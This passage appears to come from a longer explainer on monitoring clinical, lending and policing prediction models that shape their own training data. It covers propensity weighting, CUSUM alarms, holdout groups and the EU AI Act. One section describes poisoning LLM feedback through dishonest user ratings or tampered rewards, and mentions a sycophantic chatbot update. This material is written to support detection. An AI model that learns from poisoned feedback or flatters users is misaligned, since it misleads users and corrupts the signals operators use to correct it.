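In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) compared the number of readmissions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center with the number a model predicted, for each month from January 2018 to March 2022. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no significant trend for two and a half years but seemed to fall in the last year. Either the hospital was preventing more readmissions or the model had begun to overestimate risk, and the ratio alone doesn't show which.

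A change in how staff use a model can also look like deterioration. At the same hospital, a model that predicts suicidal behaviour flagged a median of 19 patients for every one it correctly identified. In February 2021, the figure rose to 136 after the hospital started applying the model to a much broader population. Among the original kinds of patient, it was only 22.

Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, propose checking each prediction as its outcome becomes known and using the results to keep the model up to date. They note that 13 years passed between the first and second versions of EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery. But an automatic update would correct for Vanderbilt's falling ratio as if it were an error. If better care caused the fall, this would be the naive updating that Liley and colleagues warned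 about.

### What a hospital could monitor

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways to monitor a simulated readmission model. For each patient, the model predicts the risk of an unplanned return within 30 days, both with and without a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. The clinician sees the predictions and chooses one option, so the hospital never observes the outcome of the other.

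Feng and colleagues want to know how accurate each prediction would be if every patient received the care it assumes. This is a causal question because the answer depends on outcomes under choices that clinicians did not make. The researchers consider three monitoring criteria, based partly on two common measures of accuracy. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who return, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't.

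| Criterion | When to raise an alarm | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Either predictive value falls below a set level | A decline in one group can disappear in the average |
| Accuracy by group | Either value falls below its set level in any chosen group | Needs more data at the start, and a correction for testing many groups |
| Overconfidence | Predicted risks are more extreme than true risks, by more than a set margin, in any group | Harder to interpret, and can respond to a small group that the model never fitted well |

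For example, with a margin of two percentage points, a predicted risk of 80% is overconfident if the true risk is below 78%, and a predicted risk of 20% is overconfident if the true risk is above 22%.

### Correcting for clinicians' choices

Suppose the model flags 200 patients as likely to return if they receive no follow-up. Without follow-up, 60 of the 100 who are severely ill would return, as would 20 of the other 100. The positive predictive value without follow-up is therefore 80/200, or 40%.

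Clinicians arrange follow-up for 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the others. Among the patients left without follow-up, 12 of the 20 who are severely ill return, as do 16 of the 80 others. A direct calculation therefore gives 28 returns among 100 patients, and the model's predictive value appears to be only 28%.

Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by giving each patient a weight of one divided by their chance of receiving the care they received. A severely ill patient had a 20% chance of going without follow-up, so counts as five patients. Each of the others had an 80% chance and counts as 1.25. The weighted number of returns is 12 × 5 + 16 × 1.25 = 80 out of 200, which gives the correct value of 40%. Ensign and colleagues' correction for crime logs uses the same principle.

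The method needs two assumptions when clinicians choose freely:

- **Positivity:** every kind of patient has some chance of each option. If clinicians arranged follow-up for all the severely ill patients, the records would contain no severely ill patients without it, and no weight could make up for their absence. Feng and colleagues note that this is more likely to happen the more accurate a model is.
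- **Conditional exchangeability:** the records include everything that affects both the clinician's choice and the patient's outcome. This fails if clinicians arrange more follow-up for people who live alone, those people are likelier to return, and the records don't show who lives alone. The hospital cannot verify this assumption from its records.

The hospital also has to estimate clinicians' choices before it can calculate the weights. Feng and colleagues suggest a preliminary period in which clinicians use the model and analysts study how they respond. This exposes patients to the model before monitoring begins. The analysts must also watch for later changes in clinicians' habits, which would make the weights wrong.

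If the hospital instead assigns follow-up at random, it knows each patient's chance of getting an appointment and satisfies both assumptions by design. It can still give high-risk patients a higher chance.

The overconfidence criterion compares the prediction for the care a patient received with that patient's outcome, so it doesn't need the weights, the positivity assumption or the preliminary period. It still requires conditional exchangeability when applied to ordinary records.

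### How quickly the methods raise an alarm

Feng and colleagues base their alarms on CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from industrial quality control. To monitor a positive predictive value that should be at least 40%, an analyst adds 0.4 to a running total for each flagged patient who doesn't return and subtracts 0.6 for each one who does. On average, the total stays level if the predictive value is 40% and rises by about 10 for every 100 flagged patients if it drops to 30%.

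The analyst calculates this total from every possible starting date and uses the largest, so a long period of good performance cannot hide a recent decline. An alarm goes off when the largest total passes a limit. In the simulations, the limits were set to keep the chance of a false alarm to 10% over 4,000 time steps.

The researchers made patients' risk rise suddenly after 500 steps. They tried 12 variations, which differed in the size of the rise and in the type of care and patients it affected. The rise affected either all patients, a group that the analysts were already monitoring, or a group that didn't match any they monitored.

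Monitoring the uncorrected predictive values gave erratic results. It was the fastest method when the risk rose for everyone, but partly because the positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians started acting on the model. In some other variations, it was among the slowest methods. A fast alarm is of limited use if the hospital can't tell whether the model has become worse or the follow-up is working.

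Among the corrected methods, the overconfidence criterion was consistently the most likely to detect the problem. Its advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Average accuracy was sometimes better than accuracy by group and sometimes worse, depending on how widespread the change was and whether the analysts had defined the affected group in advance.

Randomising care sped up detection only when the change affected patients with follow-up. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without follow-up, because clinicians usually chose no follow-up and randomisation left fewer such patients to observe. Randomisation made little difference to the overconfidence criterion. Feng and colleagues therefore consider that criterion, applied to ordinary records, a reasonable choice for this case, although the hospital may have to recalibrate the model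 first.

The comparison shows more about speed of detection than about false alarms, because the model deteriorated in every variation. It also does not show what happens when the records omit a reason for clinicians' choices, which is likely in a real hospital. And it covers only one kind of feedback. It does not cover, for example, the possibility that a hospital may more readily readmit emergency patients because the model gave them high scores, which would make those scores look correct.

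### Holdout groups and their size

A holdout group keeps some cases free of the model's influence from the start. The operator chooses people at random, calculates no score for them and gives them the care they would have received without a model. It then trains the next version of the model on their outcomes.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large this group should be. Patients who had a score but received no treatment cannot replace it, because seeing the score may have influenced the decision not to treat them. If the operator holds out n people from a population of N, the total cost is

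k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average harm to a person without a score, such as the chance of falling ill. The average harm to everyone else, k₂(n), depends on how accurate a score the operator can train on the n people without one. Increasing n leaves more people without a score but improves the score for the rest.

Suppose 3% of people fall ill without a score, and a score trained on a held-out group of n people reduces this to 2% plus 100%/n. A score trained on 100 people is no better than none. The fewest people fall ill in total when the held-out group has √(N/0.01) people, where N is the population. That is about 3,200 people in a population of 100,000 and 6,300 in a population of 400,000. The best group size doubles when the population quadruples, so the share of people held out falls from 3.2% to 1.6%.

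Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Aspirin can reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia but has risks of its own, so doctors use the score to decide who should take it. Naive updating could make the next score dangerously low for women who need aspirin.

In a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, the best holdout group is about 10,270 of the 400,000 women, or 2.6% (90% confidence interval about 8,100 to 12,400). A second method, which assumes less about how accuracy improves with more data, gives about 13,300. The expected number of cases over five years is almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring towards a slightly larger group, because the number of cases can rise faster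 below the optimum than above it. They lacked the score's original data and used synthetic records to estimate how its accuracy would improve.

### The ethical objection

The obvious objection to a holdout group is that the women in it would go without a score that helps doctors prevent a serious illness. The paper's figures imply about 17 to 32 extra cases in the group over five years, depending on which of its two estimates of the illness rate without a score one uses. Using the score would prevent roughly 600 to 1,200 cases in the whole population over the same period. These calculations don't show how many of those cases a poorly updated score would fail to prevent.

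Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdout confines the harm to a small group, while the alternatives, never updating the score or updating it naively, give everyone a less accurate score. They prove that under either alternative the extra harm grows at least in proportion to the population. With a holdout, it can grow only as the population to the power 2/3, provided that the score is also updated more often for larger populations. If the population becomes eight times as large, the extra harm grows about fourfold with a holdout and at least eightfold without one. The proof assumes that people's true risks keep changing and that a more accurate score prevents more harm.

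The researchers accept that this argument is stronger for tooth decay than for a life-threatening illness. If it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, a holdout is impossible and updates to the model will be less accurate for everyone. Comparing total harm and benefit also doesn't settle whether a holdout is fair, because the people held out bear the risk while later patients receive most of the benefit.

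A holdout can fail if clinicians learn which patients usually score highly and treat similar patients in the holdout group as if they had seen a high score. Where ethically acceptable, assigning whole groups of clinicians to work with or without scores would reduce this problem.

### Random exploration and independent data

Holding people out removes the model's influence but not the influence of human decisions, so outcomes would still be missing for loans that staff refuse and places that officers don't patrol.

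Random exploration can fill these gaps. The operator occasionally makes a random decision, with a known probability, to observe an outcome it would otherwise miss. Feng and colleagues' simulations, for example, use random follow-up appointments.

Suppose a lender would normally refuse 10,000 applicants but approves a random 2% of them. It makes 200 extra loans, and if 30% of these borrowers default, it can estimate the group's default rate to within about six percentage points. The lender loses money on the 60 defaults, which may also harm the borrowers' credit records. But 140 people who can repay get loans they would otherwise have been refused, and the lender learns that the group is less risky than a blanket refusal implies. When it retrains the model, it should count each of the 200 borrowers as 50 applicants.

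In medicine, a holdout is often easier to justify than random treatment, because patients in the holdout still benefit from a clinician's judgement. The noise test and CheckerBoard also interfere with live decisions, but they are used to detect a loop rather than to supply representative data for the next model.

A police force can compare its forecasts with independent data, such as a survey of crime victims, because patrols don't directly determine who answers a survey. If the forecasts increasingly single out one district but the survey shows no change there, patrol discoveries may be distorting the crime log. This comparison doesn't require anyone to go without a score or receive a random decision.

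Surveys are usually too coarse for retraining a model that forecasts crime in small map squares. The survey that Akpinar and colleagues used in Bogotá reached an average of only about 530 residents per district. An estimate that 13% of a district's residents had been victims would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. If 28% of those victims had reported the crime, that figure's margin would be about 11 points. Such a survey can reveal a large difference between districts but would probably miss a slow change. It also reveals little about drug dealing and other offences without an identifiable victim.

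### Watching for manipulated feedback

Operators also need to check whether someone is manipulating the feedback. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to do this for applications built on large language models. Several of its warning signs concern user ratings and the reward scores used to train or adjust a model.

| What to monitor | Warning sign |
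|---|---|
| Reward scores | A sudden or lasting shift in the scores for one type of action |
| User approval and policy compliance | Approval rises while the system breaks its rules more often |
| Rewards and safety | Less safe answers earn higher rewards than safer ones |
| Source and timing of ratings | A surge from one region, or ratings that arrive at fixed intervals |
| Transmission of feedback | The feedback that users' software sent differs from what the operator received |

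Approval of a customer-service chatbot might rise from 70% to 80% while the share of answers that leak private information rises from 1% to 3%. Users could be rewarding the leaks, and in that case training on their ratings would make the leaks more common. Zhang and colleagues call this combination of rising approval and rising leaks a strong sign of a poisoned feedback loop.

Their paper sets out a position and reports no test of these checks. It gives no detection or false alarm rates, and it doesn't establish how large a shift should trigger an alarm.

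These checks might catch some of the attacks described earlier and miss others. Comparing the feedback sent with the feedback received could expose an attacker who changes a bandit algorithm's rewards in transit, as in Jun and colleagues' study. It would not expose the attack in Hillel and colleagues' study, in which a user submits real ratings through the normal interface. That attack had a measurable effect with as few as 100 malicious examples, so it might not produce a noticeable surge. A false claim about finance might also break no content rule, in which case measured compliance would not change.

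The check on approval and compliance also depends on measuring the right kind of compliance. Users seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, so a fall in compliance could have gone unnoticed. The compliance measure should also be independent of the ratings, because manipulation could distort both measures if a model trained on the same ratings scores compliance.

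A correct alarm doesn't prove that anyone attacked the system. Honest users can give flattering answers high ratings, and when a company relaxes a rule, approval and apparent violations may rise together until it updates its compliance test. An operator would have to examine who submitted the ratings and which answers they rated highly before blaming an attacker.

### The duty in the EU AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) will soon require some companies in the European Union to address feedback loops. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or market them under their own name, must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also take appropriate measures against any loops that occur.

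Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Its law-enforcement entries mostly concern assessing individuals and evidence, so a program that forecasts only where crimes will happen, as PredPol did, may fall outside them. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The duty does not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

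| High-risk system | When the duty applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems released before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design, except for systems intended for public authorities |
| Earlier systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The words "continue to learn" plainly cover a model that updates itself every night, but a provider might argue that they don't cover a fixed model, even one whose decisions keep changing its inputs. It is also unclear whether they cover a system that the provider replaces with a newly trained version every few years. Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people, which might cover some of these cases.

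The article also requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data. This is part of a requirement to resist "unauthorised third parties", and it is unclear whether that phrase includes a user who is allowed to rate answers but does so dishonestly. Many general-purpose chatbots would not count as high-risk systems, so the article would not apply to them.

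The article doesn't specify how to measure a feedback loop. It sets no threshold, sample size or testing schedule, and it doesn't require a holdout group or randomised decisions. Under the article, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the difficulties of putting the article into practice, partly to help develop such methods.

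Technical standards are meant to supply more detail, but delays in preparing them were one reason for the postponement. The amended Act also calls for Commission guidelines on applying Article 15 and the other requirements for high-risk systems. Until standards or guidelines settle how to measure accuracy, two providers could assess the same readmission model differently. One might report a falling ratio of actual to predicted readmissions as a loss of accuracy, while the other corrects for follow-up care and finds the model as accurate as before.
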